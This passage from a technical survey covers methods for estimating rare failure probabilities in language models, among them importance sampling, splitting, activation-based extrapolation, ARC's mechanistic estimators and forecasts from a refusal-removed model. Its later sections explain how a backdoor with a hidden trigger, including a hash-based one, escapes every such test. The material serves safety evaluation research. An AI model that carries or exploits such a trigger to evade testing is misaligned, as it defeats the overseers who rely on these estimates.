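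The walks also revealed a type of failure the researchers might not have thought to look for. Many of the least readable stories were mostly one syllable repeated dozens of times, as in the name "Trurururu". Nothing like them would appear in the training data, yet the model gave them a high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting repeated tokens as a quick way to filter out such outputs while the model is still writing. They also had to cap the readability score at 15, because a few outputs with both extreme scores and high probabilities made the walk reject almost every change.

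The main histograms took around a billion generated tokens. Google's Gemini models processed that many every few seconds in 2025, so the computation would be manageable for a large developer. A score that changes gradually is harder to obtain. For a property absent from nearly all outputs, Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smooth proxy that correlates with it. Even a smooth proxy may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues gave the walk the same surrogate that guides their own training, the walk found none of the test tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

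## Estimating a failure without observing it

All the methods so far work by counting failures. Importance sampling and splitting make failures easier to find, but if none turns up, the estimate is zero. Another group of methods measures a quantity on runs that didn't fail and extrapolates from it to the probability of failure. The extrapolation relies on an assumption about how the data continue beyond what was observed, and the estimate can't be better than that assumption.

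The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, favours this approach even though it did worse on their benchmark. ARC argues that finding a failing input may sometimes take an unrealistic amount of computing, which would make importance sampling useless. Its other reason is that a developer could train a model to lower an extrapolated estimate without having a single failure to train on. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which needs failing inputs.

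If no sampled prompt contains a hidden trigger, these methods can detect it only through some trace it leaves in whatever they measure.

### A bell curve for the logit gap

The simplest of these methods is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the target event is that a chosen token t has the highest logit. GLD runs the model on random prompts and records the gap, which is t's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The gap is negative on ordinary prompts and positive when the event occurs. GLD fits a normal distribution to the recorded gaps and calculates the probability of a gap above zero. For example, if the average gap is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the average, and the estimate is about one in a billion.

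This assumes that the bell shape holds far beyond the data. The benchmark allowed 65,536 prompts, and the largest of that many draws from a true bell curve is only about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Small errors in the fit beyond that point can change the estimate greatly. If the true tail is 9% wider than the fitted one, zero is 5.5 standard deviations away instead of six, and the true probability is 19 times the estimate.

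Wu and Hilton meant GLD as a baseline. They replaced its bell-curve formula with a similar one and fitted the new formula's four constants to tokens with known probabilities. Even after this fitting, GLD's average loss was only about 5% below that of the best constant guess.

### Recombining the parts of an activation

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, uses more of the model's internal state. The last activation in the benchmark's models is a list of 512 numbers, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits. QLD works as follows:

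1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the last activation each time.
2. *Whiten* the activations, which means rescaling and rotating them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output t. Its direction leads from the average activation to the nearest failing one.
4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a part b containing everything else.
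5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different prompts, and report the share of the n² combinations that would make the model output t.

Checking a combination requires only the final matrix, not another run of the model. 65,536 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, enough for an event of probability 10⁻⁹ to show up among them.

The gain comes from the last step, which combines every a with every b. If a failure needs two independent conditions, one visible in a and the other in b, each with probability 10⁻⁴, then the failure has probability 10⁻⁸ and occurs about once in 100 million sampled prompts. But 30,000 prompts contain about three with the condition in a and about three with the condition in b. Combining them gives about nine failures among 900 million combinations, which is the correct rate of 10⁻⁸. In general, if each condition has probability √p, about 1/√p prompts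 are enough for each to appear about once, whereas plain sampling needs about 1/p prompts to produce one failure.

The saving is smaller if the split is uneven. Say that a and b are single numbers that follow standard bell curves, and that the model fails when αa + βb exceeds a high threshold h, where α² + β² = 1. Then p is roughly e^(−h²/2). The largest of n draws from a standard bell curve is about √(2 ln n), so the best combination reaches about (α + β)√(2 ln n). Setting this equal to h gives the number of prompts needed for a first failing combination:

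n ≈ p^(−1/(α+β)²).

For p = 10⁻⁹, the estimate needs about 32,000 prompts if a and b matter equally, 100,000 if b matters twice as much as a, and a billion, the same as plain sampling, if only one of them matters. In the benchmark's models, a has one dimension and b has 511, so if the direction for a were chosen at random, b would account for almost all of the effect. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for an especially important direction.

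QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated, and rare events have little effect on correlation. In the example with two conditions, if the conditions never occur together, the true probability of failure is zero instead of 10⁻⁸, yet their correlation is only −0.0001. If they occur together once in a million prompts, 100 times as often as they would if they were independent, the correlation is still only 0.01.

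| Method | Average loss, 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Better of ITGIS and MHIS | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate with a loss of 2.16 is either 4.7 times too low or about 23 times too high. QLD's results on the four-layer model also varied a lot between input distributions. It did much better than the constant on random English words (1.57 against 2.70) but hardly any better on strings of hexadecimal characters (2.43 against 2.48).

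When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, still below that of importance sampling. More samples should eventually remove the error from an uneven split, so the remaining error probably comes from the independence assumption, which more sampling cannot fix.

The comparison is slightly unfair to QLD. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in how its public code searches for the shortest failing vector, and QLD's results improved after they fixed it. QLD also reuses the same activations for all 256 target tokens, while ITGIS and MHIS need new model runs for each one.

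### Splitting inside a fitted distribution

Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), from July 2026, also starts from whitened activations. It fits a probability distribution to them instead of recombining them, then runs multilevel splitting inside that distribution. The score is the same logit gap that GLD uses. Like RARETRAP, GA-AMLS moves through lists of numbers instead of editing prompts, so its random walk can take steps of any size.

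The algorithm starts with 2,000 activations from real prompts. At each level, it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves every copy through 900 small steps. Each step combines random noise with a pull towards activations that are more typical under the fitted distribution. The algorithm rejects any step that takes the score below the current level's threshold. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

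GA-AMLS also makes an independence assumption, because its fitted distribution treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent. Each coordinate follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails.

ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS largely avoids this, because the gap keeps giving the walk a direction to move in. QLD avoids it too, but it tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. With a loss that penalizes over- and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS averaged 17 against QLD's 67 on the one-layer model, 51 against 54 on the two-layer model, and 28 against 47 on the four-layer model. (QLD comes out ahead if underestimates count for much more.)

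GA-AMLS's lead comes from the rarest tokens. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better, by 15 to 89 on the two-layer model and by 10 to 31 on the four-layer model. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token.

A poorly fitting tail can make the estimate far too low. Parulekar and Liu tried different tails on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal distribution, using the two-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. Bell-curve tails produced 11 such estimates, the Student-t tails they had chosen produced one, and still heavier tails produced none. The choice made much less difference on two other distributions. A tester with a new distribution wouldn't know how much the choice mattered, because finding out requires the true probabilities.

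Repeating the estimate doesn't help either. Five runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, while the errors for different tokens spanned one to three orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu checked that the random walks were moving around properly, and blame the fit for the worst underestimates.

### Traces of a trigger in the activations

In the three-token example, 65,536 random prompts include about 200 that match one trigger token, and probably none that match two. If the model's last activation changes with each match, those 200 prompts contain some information about the trigger, but QLD could make little use of it. No matter how QLD splits the activations, one of the two parts has to account for at least two of the three tokens. Only one prompt in a million contains a given pair, so QLD would need at least about a million prompts, which is far fewer than a billion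 but 15 times the benchmark's budget.

The backdoor might instead leave the last activation unchanged until all three tokens match. The recorded activations are then identical to those of a clean model with the same weights except for the backdoor. If the backdoor is in the earlier layers, the two models also have the same final matrix. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS use only these activations and this matrix, so they must give both models the same estimate.

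This estimate can be positive, which could mislead a tester. GA-AMLS can nearly always find some activation that would produce the target token, whether or not any prompt leads to that activation. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this limitation, which also affects QLD. For a hidden trigger of this kind, a positive estimate measures how far the fitted distribution extends towards the failing activations and is unrelated to the trigger.

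### Deducing the probability from the weights

In the longer term, ARC hopes to calculate the probability from the model's weights without running any samples. A backdoor is part of the weights even if its trigger never appears in a sample, but evidence of it is difficult to extract.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. A tester who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. By ARC's count this takes about three million samples, against 10¹⁸ for plain sampling. (Three million is optimistic. With a million samples per condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears, which makes the product zero. Measuring each to within 10% would take 300 million samples in all, still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.)

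Multiplying the probabilities relies on what Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called the presumption of independence in a 2022 ARC paper. This means treating quantities as independent until somebody identifies a reason they aren't, and then correcting the estimate. The objection about prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once applies here too, because independence depends on D as well as on the model.

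Suppose the model in the three-token example has one unit for each trigger token, which switches on when that token is in its place, and a later unit that switches on when all three are on. An algorithm that detected this structure would multiply the three probabilities of 1/1,000 together and get 10⁻⁹ without running the model.

Existing algorithms are cruder. They start from the input distribution and approximate each layer's distribution from the previous layer's. Covariance propagation, for instance, treats every layer's activations as a multidimensional bell curve. It would badly underestimate the probability of this trigger, even though the weights contain the trigger. The number of matching tokens has an average of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.055. A bell curve with those values gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ of exceeding 2.5, while the true probability of three matches is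 10⁻⁹.

ARC calls an estimator *mechanistic* if it deduces its answer from the network's structure, though ARC has no formal definition of the term. Its example is a network that takes n bits as input and returns a number. The known structure suggests an average output of zero, but the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure implies that the other inputs behave like those hundred. By the same logic, a million runs without a failure give no assurance about an untested input. This standard is too strict for everyday statistics but about right for a hidden trigger.

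### From matching sampling to beating it

Since 2025, ARC has organised this work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do as well as random sampling. Given the computing time of n runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be no larger than that of n random samples. An explanation could meet this requirement by containing the answer, so the full version requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network.

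The principle is only that an explanation exists. In a stronger version, finding one also takes no more computing than training the network did, again up to a constant factor. ARC would consider a doubling of training costs small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

However, matching sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero gives a very small squared error. If the failure probability p is 10⁻⁹, that guess has a squared error of p², or 10⁻¹⁸, while n random samples have an expected squared error of about p/n. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore meet the standard at any budget below about a billion samples. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained models.

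The results so far concern simpler objects than language models. In 2025, ARC found a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the size of the region where many randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. ARC also extended the algorithm to related problems, such as estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula.

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published a result for neural networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of Wu and Hilton.) The task was to estimate the average output of a given multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without the attention mechanism of language models. The network's weights were random, and its inputs followed a bell curve.

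The algorithm describes each layer's activations by their *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve, and are all zero for a true bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer, using the actual weights. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation, because a layer of width 256 has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, fourth-order cumulants. A more compact representation shrinks the table of highest-order cumulants by a factor equal to the width.

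On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the compute needed relative to sampling falls in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly used the more common ReLU. When they estimated the tails of the output distribution, the advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer.

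The algorithm's estimates also change smoothly with the network's weights, so a developer can train on them. Wu and colleagues used this to train a student network to imitate a random network of a different width without drawing any samples. This is a small version of ARC's ultimate goal, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

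These gains over sampling don't yet extend to triggers. The guarantee covers only the average error over random weights, so the error could still be large on an unusual network, such as a backdoored one. Trained weights also have structure that random weights lack. A language model has many more layers too, which Wu and colleagues expect to increase the error. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, but it still uses random networks.

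### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Other methods extrapolate from milder cases of the failure itself. A tester can sometimes measure a prompt's fixed-prompt probability r(x) without seeing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure r(x) for a few hundred prompts and forecast the highest value among many thousands.

They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability into a score,

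ψ = −ln(−ln r),

and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln Pr[score > ψ] ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Distributions with what is called a Gumbel tail behave this way. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts:

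rₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

It follows that −ln rₙ is proportional to n^(1/a), so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides it by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has r = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has r = 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, and the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts, 0.1 for 100,000, and about 0.3 for a million.

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each one. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that each of four models would respond with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, however small it was. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

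The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so they tended to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

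Jones and colleagues also forecast how many prompts would exceed a fixed probability when no prompt in the test set had done so. They measured the chance of a single revealing word, given the start of the harmful sentence. Their forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method.

A model can give the same harmful instructions in many ways, so the probability of one specific sentence covers only one of them. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a telltale word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. However, this version needs to observe failures, so they took extra samples whenever fewer than ten prompts had produced any.

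The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to the billions that a popular service receives requires extending the line by at least six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

A hidden trigger would make this extrapolation fail. In the three-token example, a test set of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of including the full triple. The ten highest values of r therefore come from the model's ordinary behaviour, and the line extrapolates only that behaviour. But the true maximum jumps to 1 at about a billion prompts, because prompts containing the trigger don't belong to the same tail. If each matching token raised r, the test set would give some warning, since about three of its prompts would match one token. Without such partial effects, the forecast is the same for a backdoored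 model as for a clean one.

Angell and colleagues make a related forecast from their importance-sampling estimates of r. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with r at or below some threshold τ, then the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

This was tested on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, 25 for each request. A random 30% were used to predict the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. But the chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request fell in the 70% is only about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every prompt in the 70% reworded a request that was also in the 30%. The result supports forecasts for new wordings much more than for new requests.

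If a tester takes F directly from the observed prompts and none of them exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the formula's forecast is zero for any n. A forecast above zero requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues use. With or without that assumption, a trigger that appears in none of the observed prompts contributes nothing to F.

### Extrapolating back from a less safe model

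A method from May 2026 keeps the prompt fixed and varies the model instead. It needs a less safe version of the same model, such as one from which somebody has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At every token, it mixes the logits of the two versions:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe.

The mixed model is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The tester measures how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is reasonably common. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, at least once the rate is below 50%, so the tester extends the line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the estimate for the original model is 0.01%.

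The straight line is an empirical finding, but there is reason to expect something like it because mixing logits makes the log-probability of any particular output change linearly with α, apart from the correction that makes the probabilities add up to one. When many different outputs count as failures, the log of their total probability can curve. Suppose one kind of harmful answer has a probability of 50% in the less safe model and 10⁻⁶ in the original, while another kind has a probability of 10⁻⁵ in both. A hundred runs at each α would show only the first kind. Extending the line to the original model would then give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, but the true total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

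In a test on Qwen 3 4B, the method was applied to harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate the requests that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs from those that got none. The method did this as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. Its ranking is useful for deciding which requests need more testing, but the test did not measure how close the method's probabilities are to the true ones.

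The method also outperformed a basic form of importance sampling that drew whole answers from the less safe model. The comparison did not include Angell and colleagues' blending and early switching.

Extrapolation can miss a backdoor with a hidden trigger, because removing a model's refusals doesn't add the trigger to the prompt. If the backdoor stays inactive without the trigger, the less safe model and all the mixtures will also behave normally, and the extrapolated line won't reflect the backdoor. A tester could apply the method to a testing procedure that draws new prompts each time, and measure how often it finds a failure. The prompts would still have to include the trigger, or something close enough to activate the backdoor in one of the mixtures.

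## When nothing leads the search to the trigger

Extrapolation misses a trigger that doesn't affect the quantities it measures. Methods that count failures have a similar weakness, because they need a score or gradient to steer the search towards prompts or outputs that fail. A trigger is *off the search path* if that score or gradient doesn't lead to it. The tester then usually gets either zero or an estimate that looks reliable but is far too low.

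### A score that reacts only to the complete trigger

Suppose that in the three-token example no score changes until all three tokens are in place. With the benchmark's budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, plain sampling finds the triple with probability 65,536 × 10⁻⁹, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. When it does, its estimate is 1/65,536, which is 15,000 times too high. In the other 99.993% of runs, its estimate is zero.

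The guided methods do no better:

| Method | What happens when the score is flat | Chance of meeting the trigger | Usual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Draws from D | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Zero |
| ITGIS | Every token gets the same tilt, so the proposal stays equal to D | At most 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Zero |
| MHIS | The walk accepts every swap and drifts at random | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Zero |
| Splitting | Every prompt ties, so the level never rises | At most 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Zero |
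| Cross-entropy method | The proposal stays equal to D until a first failure | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Zero |
| QLD, GLD, GA-AMLS | The recorded activations match a clean model's | At most 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Same as for a clean model |

MHIS performs worst because each prompt in its walk shares at least nine of its ten tokens with the one before. To reach the triple, the walk must already have two of the three tokens (probability 3 × 10⁻⁶), pick the remaining position (1/10) and draw the right token (1/1,000). The probability of reaching it is therefore 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the whole budget.

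Real scores vary, but the variation may be unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the score depends only on the seven irrelevant tokens, except that failing prompts always get the highest score. Every failing prompt then clears every level, so the true probability of clearing a level can never drop below 10⁻⁹. Subset simulation's running product still drops by a factor of ten per level, because the population contains no failing prompt. After 20 levels it is 10⁻²⁰. The levels rise steadily and the walks can mix well, so the run appears to be working.

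Wu and Hilton give a milder example of a failure that averaged gradients can't detect, in which the target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. No single token is better than any other on average, so ITGIS has no basis for sampling any token more often. This hardly matters with 1,000 equally likely tokens, since a match turns up once in 1,000 prompts anyway, but ITGIS would fail for the same reason on a trigger that turns up once in a billion.

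A search can also find nothing even when the score contains useful information. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' random walk on five tokens with known probabilities, using the target token's average log-probability as the score. The walks and some extra plain samples totaled 128,000 outputs per token.

| True probability | Random walk's estimate | Iterative Unalignment's estimate |
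|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Both methods used the same kind of score, so the score wasn't the problem. The walk made the two more common tokens only 1.7 and 5.8 times as frequent as in ordinary outputs, whereas training a proposal on the score put each of the five tokens in at least 17% of outputs. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the walk, because Yang and colleagues used one fixed set of bias strengths for every token, and a stronger bias might have reached the rarer ones.

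They also warn that walks can miss an event entirely and still pass the usual convergence check, the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic. This check compares the differences between walks with the variation within each walk, and walks that have all missed the event can give similar results.

The cross-entropy method failed on similar tokens. Yang and colleagues ran a version with importance weights for 300 rounds, keeping the highest-scoring outputs each time, and then drew 64,000 fresh outputs from the learned proposal. The token with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ appeared once. Plain sampling would have produced it 0.7 times on average, so the training had made almost no difference. In two further attempts, the target token, which had probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, never appeared during training.

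### A route the proposal almost never takes

A tester can see from an estimate of zero that the search found no failures, but a miss is harder to notice when the search finds only some of the failures.

Suppose a model can fail by two routes. The easy route has probability 10⁻¹⁰ and the hidden route has probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the total probability of failure is 10⁻⁹. The tester's proposal takes the easy route in half of its draws, all with equal weight, and the hidden route in one draw per million. A failure by the hidden route therefore has weight 9 × 10⁻¹⁰/10⁻⁶ = 9 × 10⁻⁴. The chance that 10,000 samples include no such failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

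| | 99% of runs | 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by the easy route | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Failures by the hidden route | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Error | 10 times too low | 90 times too high |
| Effective sample size | 5,000 | 1 |

The average over all runs is 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 × 9 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to the correct 10⁻⁹, but no single run gives an estimate close to that. A typical run has a calculated standard error of 1%, so the tester would report 10⁻¹⁰ give or take 2%. The diagnostics show a problem only in the one run in a hundred that contains evidence of the hidden route. A tester who repeated the estimate a few times and took the median or discarded outliers would lose that evidence.

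This proposal is reasonable. About 3 million samples would give a 95% chance of seeing the hidden route, and 81 million would bring the error down to 10%, whereas plain sampling would need 100 billion. But the first 10,000 samples give the tester no reason to continue.

Repeated runs can also make a method with this fault look good in an evaluation. The usual measure is the average squared relative error, which in the example has a true value of about 80, nearly all from the rare overestimates. But 50 runs have a 61% chance of containing no overestimates, and the measured value is then 0.81, because an underestimate contributes at most 1. Yang and colleagues found an instance of this in their own tests. For the token "TheNitrome", whose probability is about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, the worst of any token they plotted. Yet by squared relative error, their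 method improved on plain sampling more for this token than for any other.

Weighted Ensemble has produced the same pattern on a language model. Its estimate is right on average even if the partial outputs are grouped at random, but when Liu and colleagues grouped them this way, 91% of runs returned zero, slightly more than the 84% expected from plain sampling. The mean was still 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, against a reference of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the runs that found a toxic story must have averaged about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 20 times the reference. (The published percentages fit 31 zeros in 34 runs better than the stated 40 runs.) Random grouping also had the highest effective sample size in the comparison, more than five times that of any other method.

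### A score that leads somewhere harmless

A misleading score can be worse than none. Suppose the three-token example also has a decoy, a harmless token outside the trigger that, in first position, raises the score more than anything short of a failure does. Splitting soon keeps only prompts that begin with the decoy. A walk can still reach the trigger, but only if it picks up the second and third trigger tokens by chance while the decoy stays in place, and then replaces the decoy with the first trigger token. If nothing else affects the score, the chance of this is about 10⁻¹⁰ per step, a third of what it was with a flat score. If an ITGIS proposal gives the decoy a probability of 0.9 in first position, the other 999 tokens share the remaining 0.1, so the trigger is ten times rarer under the proposal than under D.

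Engineers have studied this problem in systems with only a few inputs, where one can see what goes wrong. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed several examples where subset simulation does not work. In the simplest, the input is two independent numbers, u₁ and u₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or if u₂ exceeds 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. More than 99% of failures therefore come from u₁. But the score barely changes with u₁ until u₁ reaches 3.5, while it rises quickly with u₂ until u₂ passes 2, and then more slowly.

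Breitung used 500 samples per level and kept the best tenth. At the first level, about half of the survivors have a high u₁ and half a high u₂. To pass the next level, a sample needs a u₂ above about 2.3 or a u₁ above about 3.7. An average of only 0.5 of the 500 samples pass through u₁, so more often than not, none are left on that route. The remaining samples then move steadily toward u₂ = 5, and the final estimate is near 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) confirms the true figure of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 100 million plain samples.

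A better score would make these failures easy to find. If the score measured how far u₁ is from 4 and u₂ from 5, and used the smaller distance, the early levels would favour u₁ and subset simulation would get the right answer, even though both scores describe exactly the same failures. (Breitung makes this point with another pair of scores, reporting 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ for one and 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ for the other, but the second formula as printed should lead the search to the right region.) Since the output of subset simulation doesn't show whether the search went to the wrong region, Breitung recommends using it only where some other method can verify the result. This condition is hard to meet for a language model, because most testers turn to subset simulation when they have no other method.

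Importance sampling can also fail. A standard way to build a proposal is to find the most likely way for the rare event to happen and make that way typical under the proposal. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that the variance of the resulting estimate can shrink more slowly than plain sampling's, grow as the event gets rarer, or even be infinite. In all their examples, the event can happen in more than one way.

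For example, suppose a system draws one number from a standard bell curve and fails if the number is above 4 or below −5. Following the recipe, the tester shifts the curve to centre it on 4. Half of the draws now fail, and about 450 draws are enough to estimate the probability of exceeding 4 with a 10% error. But a draw below −5 would have a weight of more than 10¹². The possibility of such draws makes the variance of the estimated total failure probability 44 billion times that of plain sampling.

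In practice nobody would ever see one, since the chance is about 10⁻¹⁹ per draw. Every real run would give about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is only 0.9% too low, so the variance can be very large even when the actual error is tiny. If the tester had instead centred the curve on −5, every real run would give 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than a hundred times too low, and the runs would look just as consistent. The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the tester finds the more likely route, and a score like Breitung's would lead the tester to the wrong one.

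Something similar may have happened when Liu and colleagues ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo on Llama-3.1-8B, using a request about illegal goods that gets a harmful answer 0.25% of the time. Five runs of 1,024 samples produced no harmful answers, so the estimated probability was zero. The same number of plain samples would contain about 13 harmful answers on average, and the chance of getting none would be roughly three in a million. Either the learned scores steered the outputs away from the failures, or repeated copying left too few different openings. On two other requests, the method's estimates were 54% and 79% too low.

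### A condition that nobody can search for

A model could also compute a cryptographic hash of the prompt and fail only if the result equals a stored value. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. A good one scrambles the text so thoroughly that nobody knows a better way to find a text with a chosen hash than trying texts one by one. A text whose hash differs from the stored value in a single bit is no closer to the trigger than any other text, so the score is flat again. With a 256-bit hash, a tester couldn't find the trigger even after reading the condition from the model's weights.

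The tester could still estimate its probability. If the hash behaves like a string of coin flips, each bit matches with probability 1/2. A 30-bit value then matches with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a 256-bit value with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸. The presumption of independence is most plausible here, because designers of hash functions try to remove every pattern that could contradict it. In QLD, Wu and Hilton apply the same presumption to two parts of an activation, where it is much less plausible.

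For the shorter hash, this estimate is far more accurate than sampling could be. There are 10³⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and about 9 × 10²⁰ of them should match a given 30-bit value. If the hash is as good as random, the actual number will differ from that by around 3 × 10¹⁰, a relative error of 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The longer hash is less straightforward. The expected number of matching prompts is now about 10⁻⁴⁷, so there is almost certainly no match among the ten-token prompts and the true probability is exactly zero. The figure of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is an average over hashes one might have met, and no particular model has that failure rate. It also assumes that the stored value has nothing to do with D. Somebody who plants a backdoor wants a trigger that works, and would probably choose a prompt first and store its hash. If that prompt has ten tokens, at least one input matches, the true probability is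 at least 10⁻³⁰, and the estimate is too low by a factor of about 10⁴⁷. (Neither probability would matter for accidental failures, but the person who planted the backdoor can use it at will.)

All this requires the tester to recognise that the model contains a hash. None of the estimators described so far detects one in a language model, and those that count failures would give an estimate of zero. Still, the example shows that failures can be easy to count even when they are impossible to find, although sampling combines the two tasks.

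### What the usual remedies can recover

The obvious response to a missed route is to search with several scores. This can work for a hidden route or a decoy if at least one score leads to the main failures, but averaging the results can underestimate the total. Suppose one proposal reliably finds only the easy route, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰, and another reliably finds only the hidden one, which has probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Typical runs give those two estimates, which average 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the true total of 10⁻⁹.

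The tester should instead treat the two proposals as one mixture, taking half of the draws from each and dividing D(x) by the mixture's probability for x. Every route then has at least half the probability it had under the proposal that covers it best, and the estimate is 10⁻⁹. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) uses such mixtures to handle Glasserman and Wang's examples. However, a mixture covers only the routes that at least one of its proposals covers, so someone still has to think of a score for each route.

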